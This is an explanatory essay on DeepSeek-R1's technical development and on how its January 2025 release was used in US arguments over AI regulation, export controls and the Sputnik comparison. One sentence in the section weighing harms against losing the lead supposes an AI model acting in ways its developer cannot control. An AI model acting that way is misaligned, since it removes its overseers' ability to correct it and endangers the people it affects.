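# DeepSeek-R1's January 2025 release as an argument against US AI regulation

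## DeepSeek, its R1 model and the events of January 2025

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that anyone could download for free. According to DeepSeek's own figures, R1 matched o1, the model that had opened a new line of AI research when the American company OpenAI released it the previous September. A week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's US chart of free apps, and shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips most AI runs on, fell 17 percent in a day.

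American investors and officials soon cited R1 as proof that the United States should not regulate its own AI developers. Others cited it to argue that American limits on chip sales to China should be loosened, or that they should be better enforced. All of these arguments depend on what R1 was, who made it and with what, and what had already happened in Washington before anyone there was discussing it.

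### The company

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng, an engineer born in 1985, founded in 2016 with two classmates from Zhejiang University. High-Flyer used machine learning to trade and built large computing clusters for this purpose. In April 2023 it announced a research effort aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. That July it turned the effort into a separate company, DeepSeek, which it owned and funded, with Liang as chief executive.

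DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, gave the young company money and hardware. In the week of the market fall, the newsletter Newcomer reported SemiAnalysis's estimate that High-Flyer began building its chip cluster in 2021, before the United States restricted chip sales to China. DeepSeek was eighteen months old when it released R1, but High-Flyer had machines and people who knew how to run them before DeepSeek was founded.

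### V3, the base model

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a large language model it published in December 2024. Like other such models, V3 consists of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's size as 671 billion parameters and its training data as 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). V3 uses only 37 billion of those parameters for any given token, because it contains many specialised sub-networks and sends each token to a few of them. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces the amount of calculation.

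Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the usual measure of that calculation. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token. For V3 that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. Governments have also written training compute thresholds into rules to identify the models they want to be told about.

DeepSeek trained V3 in under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had modified to stay within American export limits. The company put the computing cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Much of the later commentary wrongly attributed this figure to R1.

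V3 built on earlier work. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces its mixture-of-experts design to a Google translation system of 2020 and to the Mixtral language model of January 2024. DeepSeek published a paper on its own variant that same month, and had also tried out V3's main components in V2. People who followed the technical literature had a year of warning, but most of those who reacted in late January 2025 did not follow it.

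### How DeepSeek made R1 from V3

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1 had introduced reasoning models to the public before R1's release.

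Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure in detail. They began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, to find out how far reinforcement learning could go without any human examples of reasoning. For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program then checked the results, comparing the final number with the known solution or running the code against test cases, and gave a reward for a correct answer and another for the right layout. Nobody graded the steps in between. Each answer then received a score relative to the other 15:

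$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point, that the rest earn 0, and that all have the right layout. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training pushes the model towards the correct answers and, less strongly, away from the wrong ones. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The method saves memory and computing because it does not need the second network that the standard technique used to estimate how well an attempt was going.

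Over 10,400 training rounds, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew much longer. The model increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches, although the researchers had shown it no examples of doing so.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, Guo and colleagues started again from V3's base version and first trained it on a few thousand readable worked examples. They then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, collected good solutions from the resulting model, and trained on those together with ordinary writing and question-answering. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpful and harmless replies. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the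 same mathematics examination, barely above R1-Zero. The extra stages helped much more with following instructions and writing answers that people like to read. The team had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where testing each attempt takes a long time, and R1 improved on V3 only modestly in that area.

DeepSeek published V3 before R1, but an early R1-type model already existed when V3 came out. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* acknowledges that the chat version of V3 was trained partly on that early model's outputs. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. DeepSeek had also put a preview of R1 online in November 2024.

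### The release

In its release note of 20 January, DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1" and published the model under the MIT License, a permissive software licence that allows commercial use. It also released six smaller models distilled from R1 and allowed users to distil R1 further.

R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its trained parameters (the "weights") and anyone can download, run and change it. DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source", a broader claim than its release supports, because the company did not release the training data. The published parameters matter most for policy because DeepSeek cannot recall the copies of R1 that other people hold, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it.

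### What happened when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3 and its technical report |
| Monday 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1. Donald Trump, on his first day back in office, revokes the Biden order on AI |
| Thursday 23 January | Trump signs a new order on AI |
| Sunday 26 January | The investor Marc Andreessen calls R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" |
| Monday 27 January | DeepSeek's app leads the US chart of free apps. Nvidia's shares fall 17 percent |
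| 28 to 31 January | The first policy essays appear |

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among much else, it required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out. The revocation was not a response to R1, but it is easy to mistake for one because of the shared date and because R1 later became a favourite argument against such rules.

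The documents rule out DeepSeek as the reason Trump revoked Biden's AI order. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists the Biden order 59th among 78 revoked measures, between one on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons were diversity programmes, border policy, inflation and "climate extremism", not China or competition in AI. He had already promised to cancel the order "on Day One" when he spoke at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 (The Washington Times, 2024), a year before DeepSeek released V3. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the pledge.

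The general argument also predated R1. In July 2024 Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, explained his support for Trump on a podcast. Fortune (2024) reported that he objected to the idea that America would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead. Six months later R1 provided a concrete example of that worry, but it could justify the revocation only after the fact.

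A justification offered late may still be sound. DeepSeek built R1 and OpenAI built o1 while the Biden order was in force, so one could fairly ask whether the order held American developers back in those months. Answering that requires evidence of how the order affected them, which R1's release does not provide.

Trump issued his second order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), three days after the release and before the public alarm. In it he promised to remove "barriers to American AI innovation", asked for an action plan within 180 days, and told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the Biden order. It does not mention DeepSeek or China. The order of 20 January was the one that revoked the Biden order, as Trump confirmed in a letter to the Speaker of the House that March, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders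 and Actions* (2025). The two orders are sometimes confused on this point because the opening of the second also mentions revoking AI policies. Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that agencies had already stopped work under the Biden order by the time the second order appeared.

The alarm came the following weekend. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported Andreessen's post on the Monday morning, when American markets were about to open sharply lower. Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) reported that the app that climbed the App Store chart that day had been available since 10 January, and named V3 as the model behind it. Investors had therefore had a week to consider R1 and longer to consider V3.

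DeepSeek's own documents date V3 to December 2024 and R1 to 20 January 2025, a week before the market fall. Some later accounts differ. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) dates R1's release to 27 January, the day of the fall, and V3 is occasionally dated to 2025. These dates make the shock look instantaneous.

On 28 January, Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predicted in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* that talk of a Sputnik moment would make the new administration more eager to deregulate. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published a long argument about DeepSeek the same week. On 31 January, Andreessen's firm posted Rampell's (2025) essay *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, which compared R1 to Sputnik at greater length.

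### Three kinds of rule

"Regulation" had several meanings in these exchanges, and R1 bears on each of them differently.

A duty to report requires a developer to give the government information about a model, such as safety test results, but the developer can still release the model when it likes. The burden is staff time and some loss of secrecy. The Biden order imposed such a duty under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law (Defense One, 2024).

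Approval before release goes much further, because a company may not offer its model to the public until a government body agrees. This could clearly harm an American developer, whose finished model would wait while a foreign rival released its own. But no federal law required such approval in January 2025. Fortune observed in the summer of 2024 that the United States had no broad rules on AI and that making them would take an act of Congress. Critics who said regulators were making American laboratories lose a race were mostly describing rules they feared, and evidence of how long such approval takes had to come from elsewhere.

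Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it. The ones at issue here mainly cover advanced AI chips sold to China. They bind the companies that sell chips and are meant to slow Chinese developers. To say that R1 discredits them is to make a claim about whether China can do without the best American hardware, which has no bearing on whether OpenAI should have to report its safety tests. Sheehan and Winter-Levy defended the controls, arguing that DeepSeek had bought most of its chips while the sales were still legal and would have done better with more. Someone can also want looser export controls and still want the government to do more about AI at home. Yasir Atalan argued in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that narrower controls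 should replace blanket ones, and he also asked the government to invest in testing AI models for bias.

Trump's revocation on 20 January removed only one of these three kinds of rule, the duty to report. No approval requirement existed, and none of the 78 measures on the list concerned the sale of chips to China.

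## The argument from R1 against AI rules, premise by premise

On 27 January 2025, as Nvidia's shares were falling, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, put most of the case against American AI rules into one post on X. He wrote that R1 showed the AI race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind the Biden order, "which hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", Quartz reported. Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* also quoted his bracketed answer, "Obviously not." Sacks was a venture capitalist by profession and had co-founded the firm Craft Ventures, so he also saw regulation from a technology investor's point of view.

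In his post, Sacks goes from a Chinese company's model to a verdict on an American executive order. That step depends on several more claims, about money, Chinese law and what is at stake, and he left most of them out. Other people in Washington made some of the missing claims over the next ten weeks.

### Who said what

Trump spoke to House Republicans in Miami on the evening of Sacks's post. He called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, but he did not blame regulation for it in the remarks Quartz quoted. He thought cheaper AI was good news because American companies could now get the same results for less money. He was also less sure of the facts than many who later quoted him, saying "nobody really knows" whether the reports about R1 were true before promising to "unleash our tech companies", according to NTD's *Trump Says China’s DeepSeek a ‘Wake-Up Call’ for US Tech Companies*.

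John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, also spoke of a wake-up call and said the country had to "step up our game". Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, came closer to Sacks's position. In Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), Cruz blamed DeepSeek's progress on the Biden administration's AI policies, which he said had "impeded" American leadership. Those policies included the limits on chip sales that Biden had imposed to hold China back.

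Adam Thierer (2025) made the most complete case from R1 against AI rules in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, his testimony of 8 April 2025 for a House subcommittee hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington research organisation whose technology programme aims at "curbing regulatory impediments". The quotation is from a note beneath *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment*, the first of three essays he wrote on R1 and appended to his testimony.

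Thierer argued that China had caught up and that R1 was only the first sign, since the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent and the start-up Manus had all released strong systems within two months. He said AI mattered to both economic growth and military power, and that whoever led in it would spread their own values. In his view, export controls could delay Chinese developers but would not stop them, so America had to move faster, which meant removing obstacles at home, above all the AI bills in state legislatures. If "fear-based policies" got in the way, he concluded, "China wins". He also told Republicans to stop threatening large technology companies and to let in more skilled immigrants.

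At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). People often list this speech among the reactions to R1, and Thierer connected the two in R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. Vance did not rest his case against regulation on DeepSeek. He warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, but his examples were security cameras and 5G equipment, and The Daily Signal (2025) noted that he gave this warning without naming China.

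Vance was also less hostile to safety rules than his reputation suggests. In *Emergency blog post*, former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage interpreted Vance's speech as leaving room for light rules aimed at the most extreme risks, and pointed out that Vance had said safety could not be thrown aside entirely.

### The six premises

Put together and filled in, the argument has six premises:

1. R1 was close to the frontier, that is, to the most capable models in existence.
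2. R1 was cheap to make, so money and advanced chips do not protect the American lead.
3. Rules were already holding American developers back.
4. Chinese developers had no such rules.
5. The further rules that people were proposing would cost American developers enough time to lose the lead.
6. Losing the lead would be worse than the harms the rules would prevent.

None of the speakers stated all six premises. Sacks asserted that rules had held American companies back and that China had none, and he assumed that R1 was good. Trump talked about its low cost. Thierer was most concerned with rules that did not exist yet and with what would follow if China led.

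The list supports two different conclusions. The first is that Trump was right to revoke the Biden order. This needs premise 3, since revoking an order that slowed nobody would not speed anyone up. The second is that Congress and the states should not pass new rules. This needs premise 5, which someone can accept while thinking that the Biden order did no harm. Sacks's post argues for the first conclusion, but most people who cited R1 afterwards were arguing for the second.

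Premise 2 is meant to make the US lead look fragile. If a small company can catch up for a few million dollars, even a short delay is dangerous. The US could accept some delay if catching up took tens of billions of dollars and chips that China could not buy.

The danger depends on the kind of delay, which premise 5 doesn't specify. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are eight months ahead. A check that holds every finished model for one month cuts the lead to seven months and leaves it there, as long as the developer keeps working on its next model in the meantime. A rule that slows research by a tenth removes 1.2 months of progress every year, and would use up the eight-month lead in under seven years if nothing else changed. Critics of regulation often describe a fixed delay but predict the consequences of a continuing slowdown.

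Sacks supported premise 4 only with the words "Obviously not." Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, replied the next day that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Thierer wrote in his second essay that DeepSeek censors R1 to comply with Communist Party directives. He meant this as a warning about Chinese values, but it also counts against premise 4, because it means DeepSeek works under a legal burden that no American competitor has. Sacks may still have been right that China imposed nothing like the Biden order's duty to report safety tests, but that difference helps his argument only if the Chinese rules burden developers less overall.

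Premise 3 divided the administration's own supporters. Vance said in Paris that America led the world in AI and that this was "no accident": "By preserving an open regulatory environment, we've encouraged American innovators to experiment". If the environment had been open all along, the Biden order can hardly have hamstrung anyone. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the software company Scale AI, called DeepSeek a wake-up call, but he also wrote, according to Fox Business, that every major breakthrough in AI had been American. Thierer recalled telling Congress in June 2024, when the Biden order was seven months old, that American developers were firmly in the lead.

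These statements are compatible with Sacks's if the order had not yet done its damage. The White House's wording, as quoted by Fox Business, suggests this reading, since it said the order's requirements "would stifle private sector innovation". That fear is reasonable, but it is a forecast, so the argument then rests on premise 5 rather than premise 3. R1 offers less support for premise 5, because DeepSeek released the model in January 2025 and it could not have benefited from rules that the US had yet to apply.

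### What R1 could be evidence for

R1 bears on the first two premises because anyone can run the model and compare it with its American competitors, and DeepSeek published figures on its computing. It is harder to tell from a Chinese model whether American rules were slowing American companies. DeepSeek's engineers would have built the same R1 whatever the US government required of OpenAI. American rules could only have changed how far ahead the American models were when R1 was released.

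A small lead has at least two possible explanations. The leader may have slowed down, or the follower may have sped up. R1's release supports the view that rules slowed the leader only if the release was more likely on that view than on its rival, that Chinese talent and cheaper methods sped up the follower. Probability theory makes this exact. Let $S$ be the view that rules were slowing American developers appreciably, $T$ the view that they were not and that talent and cheaper methods explain the result, and $E$ the event that a Chinese company released a model close to the frontier in January 2025. Then

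$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(T \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(T)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid T)}$$

The left side is the odds between the two views after the release, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The release affects the result only through the last fraction. As an invented example, suppose someone thought the two views equally likely, and would have given such a release a 50 percent chance if rules were slowing American developers and a 40 percent chance if they were not. The last fraction is then 1.25, and this person's confidence that rules were to blame should rise from 50 to about 56 percent. If the two chances were equal, it should not change. A large shift requires believing that a release like R1 would have been very unlikely without heavy American rules.

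There is little reason to believe that, because DeepSeek's efficient methods and able researchers are good rival explanations. In *What DeepSeek’s breakthrough says (and doesn’t say) about the ‘AI race’*, Thibaut (2025), who studies China at the Atlantic Council, attributed R1's low cost to DeepSeek's engineers cleverly dividing the work of a very large model among the weaker H800 chips. Thibaut added that Chinese data centres were still running on tens of thousands of chips bought before the export limits. Thierer himself wrote, in R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China’s DeepSeek Moment, Part 3*, that Chinese developers had become very good at building fast, low-cost systems, and he quoted an analyst as saying that public policy "cannot weaken the minds of China's finest researchers".

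Sacks offered another explanation within days of his post. He told Fox News there was evidence that DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's models, according to the newsletter of the advisory firm FGS Global (2025). If such distillation contributed much to R1, it weakens his argument about the Biden order. A company that learns from the leader's models will stay a short distance behind however fast the leader goes, because each new American model gives it more to learn from. The gap then depends mostly on how long copying takes. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Meyer that investors were selling because they thought a "fast follower" could capture much of the gain without paying the cost of being first.

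Premise 2 further weakens premise 3. The cheaper R1 was, the more low-cost methods explain its success and the less American rules do. Citing R1's low cost to show that the American lead is fragile therefore undermines much of the case that regulation made it fragile.

The Biden order could still have slowed American developers while better methods helped Chinese ones. Evidence of this would have to come from American companies: a finished model they held back while staff wrote a report for the government, a training run they cancelled or kept small to stay under a reporting threshold, or progress that slowed after October 2023 and picked up after January 2025. Sacks did not name a model that the order had delayed, and neither did Cruz in the remarks that Bloomberg Government reported.

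R1 still supports a weaker argument against regulation, which is that delay does more harm when a competitor is close behind. A legislator who had accepted some burden on American companies in 2024, thinking China was years behind, had good reason to reconsider after R1. This is the stronger part of Thierer's case, and it holds even if rules had not yet slowed anyone. But it requires an estimate of how much delay a particular rule would cause, which can't be derived from R1's release.

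### The opposite lesson

Some people in Washington drew the opposite conclusion from R1's release. In *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda*, the law and lobbying firm Mintz told its clients that R1 called into question the new administration's "deregulatory, hands-off approach", for two reasons. R1 had strengthened those in the White House who thought that winning the AI race required rules, including export controls on American technology companies, and companies wanted to know what rules would apply to them. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who led the House's work on AI, said that companies needed "clarity as soon as possible".

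Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, cited R1 when he urged both parties to expand their joint work on AI so that America would keep its lead (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*). Thibaut objected to the idea of a race itself, because it allowed "disingenuous arguments" that governing AI at home would cripple America in competition with China. She wanted the government to specify which uses and abilities of AI it meant to regulate, and to discuss the drawbacks of each choice openly.

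R1 is no better evidence for more government action than for less. DeepSeek built the model before Trump took office, so it cannot show that his hands-off policy had failed. It also does not show that federal standards would have kept American companies further ahead. Much of the action Mintz had in mind was tighter control of chip sales, which is a separate matter from safety rules for American developers. Mintz also saw no sign that the new Congress would speed up AI legislation.

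The disagreement shows that R1 did little to limit which policies people could use it to support. Sacks had opposed the Biden order and Schumer had wanted a larger role for Congress before either mentioned DeepSeek, and neither changed his position afterward.

### From the Biden order to state laws

After the Biden order was gone, opponents of regulation turned to state legislation. In February 2025 Thierer called the growing "patchwork" of state and local rules perhaps the greatest policy threat to American AI innovation. His R Street Institute piece *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 3* cited a tracking service that had counted well over 600 AI bills since the start of the year, most of them in the states. By the time he testified in April, there were almost 1,000 state and local proposals, and he asked Congress either to override them with a national framework or to suspend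 them.

The request was part of a "checklist" for beating China. Thierer based the list on comments R Street had sent to the White House on 15 March, when the administration was collecting advice for the AI Action Plan Trump had ordered in January. He presented to Congress, as the lesson of DeepSeek, the same policies R Street had recommended for the plan. Obernolte, who chaired the April hearing, also worried about ending up with fifty different state standards, but he presented this as a reason for Congress to act.

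A suspension of state AI rules nearly passed as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December Trump issued an executive order against state AI rules instead. Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, reported that the order said American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if the country was to dominate AI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos the following month, Sacks said that if the states had 1,200 different AI laws, "I worry that we could lose the AI race". Bove, not Sacks, mentioned DeepSeek, as an example of the Chinese progress that advocates of deregulation point to.

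R1 has even less bearing on state laws than on the Biden order, which was at least in force while DeepSeek was building the model. The bills that Thierer counted were proposals, most of them from after R1's release, so they cannot have helped DeepSeek to catch up. Many bills never become law, and those that do vary widely in what they require and of whom, so the total, whether 600, 1,000 or 1,200, doesn't measure how long any one of them would delay a frontier model. It is reasonable to prefer one national rule to fifty state ones because complying with fifty is expensive and most of the expense buys no extra safety, but that case was just as strong before DeepSeek existed.

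### Whether losing the lead would be worse than the harms

Premise 6 is the step from "rules are costly" to "we should not have them". It compares a world in which China leads in AI with the damage that unregulated American AI might do. Nobody has observed either, so no benchmark or price can test the premise, and one can only judge it by weighing the best reasons on each side.

To support the premise, Thierer compared AI with electricity and the car, technologies that spread into every industry and made the countries that mastered them rich and strong. Many of these technologies also had military uses, so a country that fell behind in AI could become weaker in almost every respect at once. Thierer argued that its values would lose ground too, because people around the world would get their information through systems that the Chinese government censors, and China was already building digital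 infrastructure in poorer countries. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee on energy and commerce, called China's rapid rise in advanced computing an "existential threat".

On this view, an international agreement to hold back would not work either. Thierer's example was the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly developing biological weapons on a huge scale. If China did the same with AI, a treaty would restrain only the countries that complied. A lost lead might also be very hard to win back, unlike a bad domestic safety rule, which can be repealed.

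Trump has also argued that winning the AI race would help to deal with the technology's risks. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said in Ireland on 13 September 2026, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). His argument has some merit, because if the most careful developers are also the most advanced, they encounter each new danger first and have some time to deal with it before others reach the same point.

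The other side points out that an American lead does not protect Americans from American systems. If a model helps someone make a weapon, or acts in ways its developer cannot control, having a Chinese competitor eight months behind does not reduce the harm. "Whoever wins AI wins" holds only if the winner controls what it has built, and in September 2026 the people closest to the technology openly doubted that. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reported that on the day before Trump spoke, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google's AI laboratory all backed a coordinated slowdown, and that more than 1,000 researchers had recently signed a statement supporting one. These executives would lose the most if slowing down handed the market to someone else.

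Vance addressed this kind of testimony in Paris. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, one should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow do keep out small ones. Brundage agreed that lawmakers should be wary, but noted that the warnings did not come only from large companies, and that company heads kept talking about catastrophe under this administration even though they had little to gain from it. A company's self-interest is a good reason to examine the details of a rule it proposes, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, particularly when independent researchers describe it too.

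A lead also improves safety only if someone is willing to give up part of it. Developers who are eight months ahead could use two months for testing and still be first. Anyone who treats every lost week as a step towards defeat can never use that time, so the claim that winning will take care of the risks is unsupported.

The premise has a logical gap as well. It compares how bad two outcomes would be, but a decision about a rule also depends on how much the rule changes the chance of each. Let $H$ be the badness of the harm, $L$ the badness of losing the lead, $\Delta p_H$ the amount by which the rule lowers the chance of the harm, and $\Delta p_L$ the amount by which it raises the chance of losing the lead. The rule is worth having if

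$$\Delta p_H \times H > \Delta p_L \times L$$

If losing the lead would be twice as bad as the harm, as the premise allows, a rule that lowers the chance of the harm by four percentage points and raises the chance of losing the lead by one is still worthwhile, because its expected benefit (4 × 1) is greater than its expected loss (1 × 2). On the same values, a slow approval process that prevented little harm would not be worthwhile. Premise 6, even if true, therefore justifies opposing only the rules that cause much delay for little protection, and identifying them requires examining each rule separately. The premise has very little force against a duty to report safety tests, and much more against an approval process that takes months.

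R1 affects only $\Delta p_L$ in this comparison. With a close competitor, the US is more likely to lose its lead through a given delay, but the loss is no worse and the harms are no milder. If American checks were futile because anyone could download an equally dangerous Chinese model, that would lower $\Delta p_H$ instead, but this is a separate objection that does not depend on who is ahead.

By November 2026 Trump was making the race argument without relying on DeepSeek. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want regulation to put America in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). This repeated premise 4, almost two years after Sacks's post, and drew the same reply. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times, a Chinese state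 newspaper, that China had built a fairly complete system of AI regulation, with specific rules for AI agents and for systems that imitate people (*涉AI，特朗普最新表态*, 2026). Xiao also denied that one country's gain in AI had to be the other's loss. A scholar speaking to a state newspaper has reasons to make these claims, but it is easy to check that the rules exist.

Ten days later, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, China, Trump said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). In the same speech he acknowledged that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety. By the next day Trump had said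 that he and Xi wanted to work together on AI safety rules, if a brief item from a minor outlet, News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), is right.

An agreement of that kind would change the comparison more than any new model could. Premise 6 is strongest when rules bind only one side, because Chinese developers then gain whatever time American developers spend on safety. If both governments imposed similar checks, each could slow down without falling behind the other. Thierer's warning about Soviet cheating would then matter a great deal, and the argument would depend on whether either country could verify what the other's laboratories were doing.

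## The comparison with Sputnik

A "Sputnik moment" is a rival's visible success that makes a country believe it has fallen behind and spurs it to act. The phrase refers to 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite. The launch alarmed the United States and led to an effort that put astronauts on the Moon. Calling R1 a Sputnik moment therefore implies that the United States should respond to it. The investors who made the comparison famous thought the remedy was fewer rules, which differs from the remedy the United States tried in 1958.

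### Andreessen's post and Rampell's essay

Andreessen's one-sentence post did not mention policy. Hetzner took R1 as a sign that China had caught up and might soon pull ahead, and readers who knew Andreessen's earlier complaints about regulation could infer an argument against it.

His colleague Alex Rampell drew a lesson from the comparison five days later, in an essay that first ran in The Free Press. He wrote that the federal government had answered Sputnik with "an expensive crash program", and that decades of American dominance in science and engineering followed. He thought R1 probably mattered more than the satellite, because software can reach billions of people at once and whoever controls AI will shape what they learn from it. He accused the Biden administration of trying to limit computing power and open models, and said it had "ended up just limiting America's lead". He concluded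 that America needed open innovation and low regulatory burdens to win.

Rampell's conclusion does not follow from the history he told, in which the government spends heavily. He also overstated Biden's order, whose reporting requirement did not bar anyone from publishing a model's parameters. His evidence about China also weakens his argument. He wrote that the number of start-ups founded there each year fell from 51,302 in 2018 to about 260 in 2024, and blamed regulatory overreach. If Chinese regulation was that destructive, R1 was developed in a far more hostile environment than any American developer faced, and it is hard to see how it could prove that light regulation decides the race.

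Many of the start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) funds build products on other companies' models. These start-ups gain when a strong model is free to download, and they have fewer lawyers than Google to deal with new rules. *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, accused Andreessen of courting Trump in the hope that the government would restrain regulators to benefit companies he finances. This financial interest does not make Rampell wrong about open models, but it may help explain why the Sputnik comparison, which recalls a federal crash programme, became an argument for deregulation.

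### What the United States did after October 1957

Sputnik 1 was an aluminium ball 22 inches across. It weighed 184 pounds, carried no scientific instruments and sent out a radio beep. A month later the Soviets launched a much heavier satellite with a dog aboard. On 6 December 1957, the rocket for the first American attempt rose about four feet and exploded in front of the world's press. The United States reached orbit on 31 January 1958 with Explorer 1. According to NASA's *65 Years Ago*, Army engineers and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had prepared it in 84 days.

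By then Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had held weeks of hearings on what had gone wrong. His subcommittee found "serious underfunding" and a badly organised space effort, as the historian Launius recounts in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*. Congress and President Eisenhower acted on both findings within a year:

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 7 February 1958 | The Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, begins funding research for the military |
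| 29 July 1958 | Eisenhower signs the law creating NASA, the civilian space agency |
| 2 September 1958 | The National Defense Education Act becomes law |

The education act paid for student loans and fellowships and gave states money to improve the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. According to WVIA (2007), a public broadcaster, the act contributed more than a billion dollars to the new science curriculum. Congress also raised the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, to $134 million for 1959, almost $100 million more than the year before.

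All of this was public spending and institution-building. American Heritage's *The Horror of Sputnik* reports that basic research grew from 0.12 percent of the national product in 1953 to 0.38 percent in 1968, but those figures start four years before the launch, so the whole rise cannot be attributed to Sputnik. Johnson's subcommittee blamed money and management for the American delay and did not suggest that safety rules had slowed the rocket builders.

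The history does not show that deregulation would have failed, either. In 1957 governments ran the satellite programs, so there was hardly a private industry to deregulate. By 2025 private companies with enormous resources were developing frontier AI. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, put the research budgets of the big technology companies at more than $200 billion a year, which he said was more than all federal research spending. Someone who agrees with Rampell could fairly answer that private capital now funds research as federal money did after Sputnik. That is a decent reply on who should pay for AI research, but it doesn't show whether a duty to report safety tests had slowed the companies doing it, and neither does anything that happened in 1958.

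Tabarrok thought America was responding to R1 in the opposite way from how it had responded to Sputnik. After 1957 it spent heavily on science, and over the same period it admitted more foreign talent and lowered tariffs. In 2025 tariffs were rising, and Trump had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 56 percent. In a follow-up on Marginal Revolution, *The Sputnik vs. Deep Seek Moment* (2025), he attributed the change mainly to the spread of zero-sum thinking, the belief that one country can gain only at another's expense.

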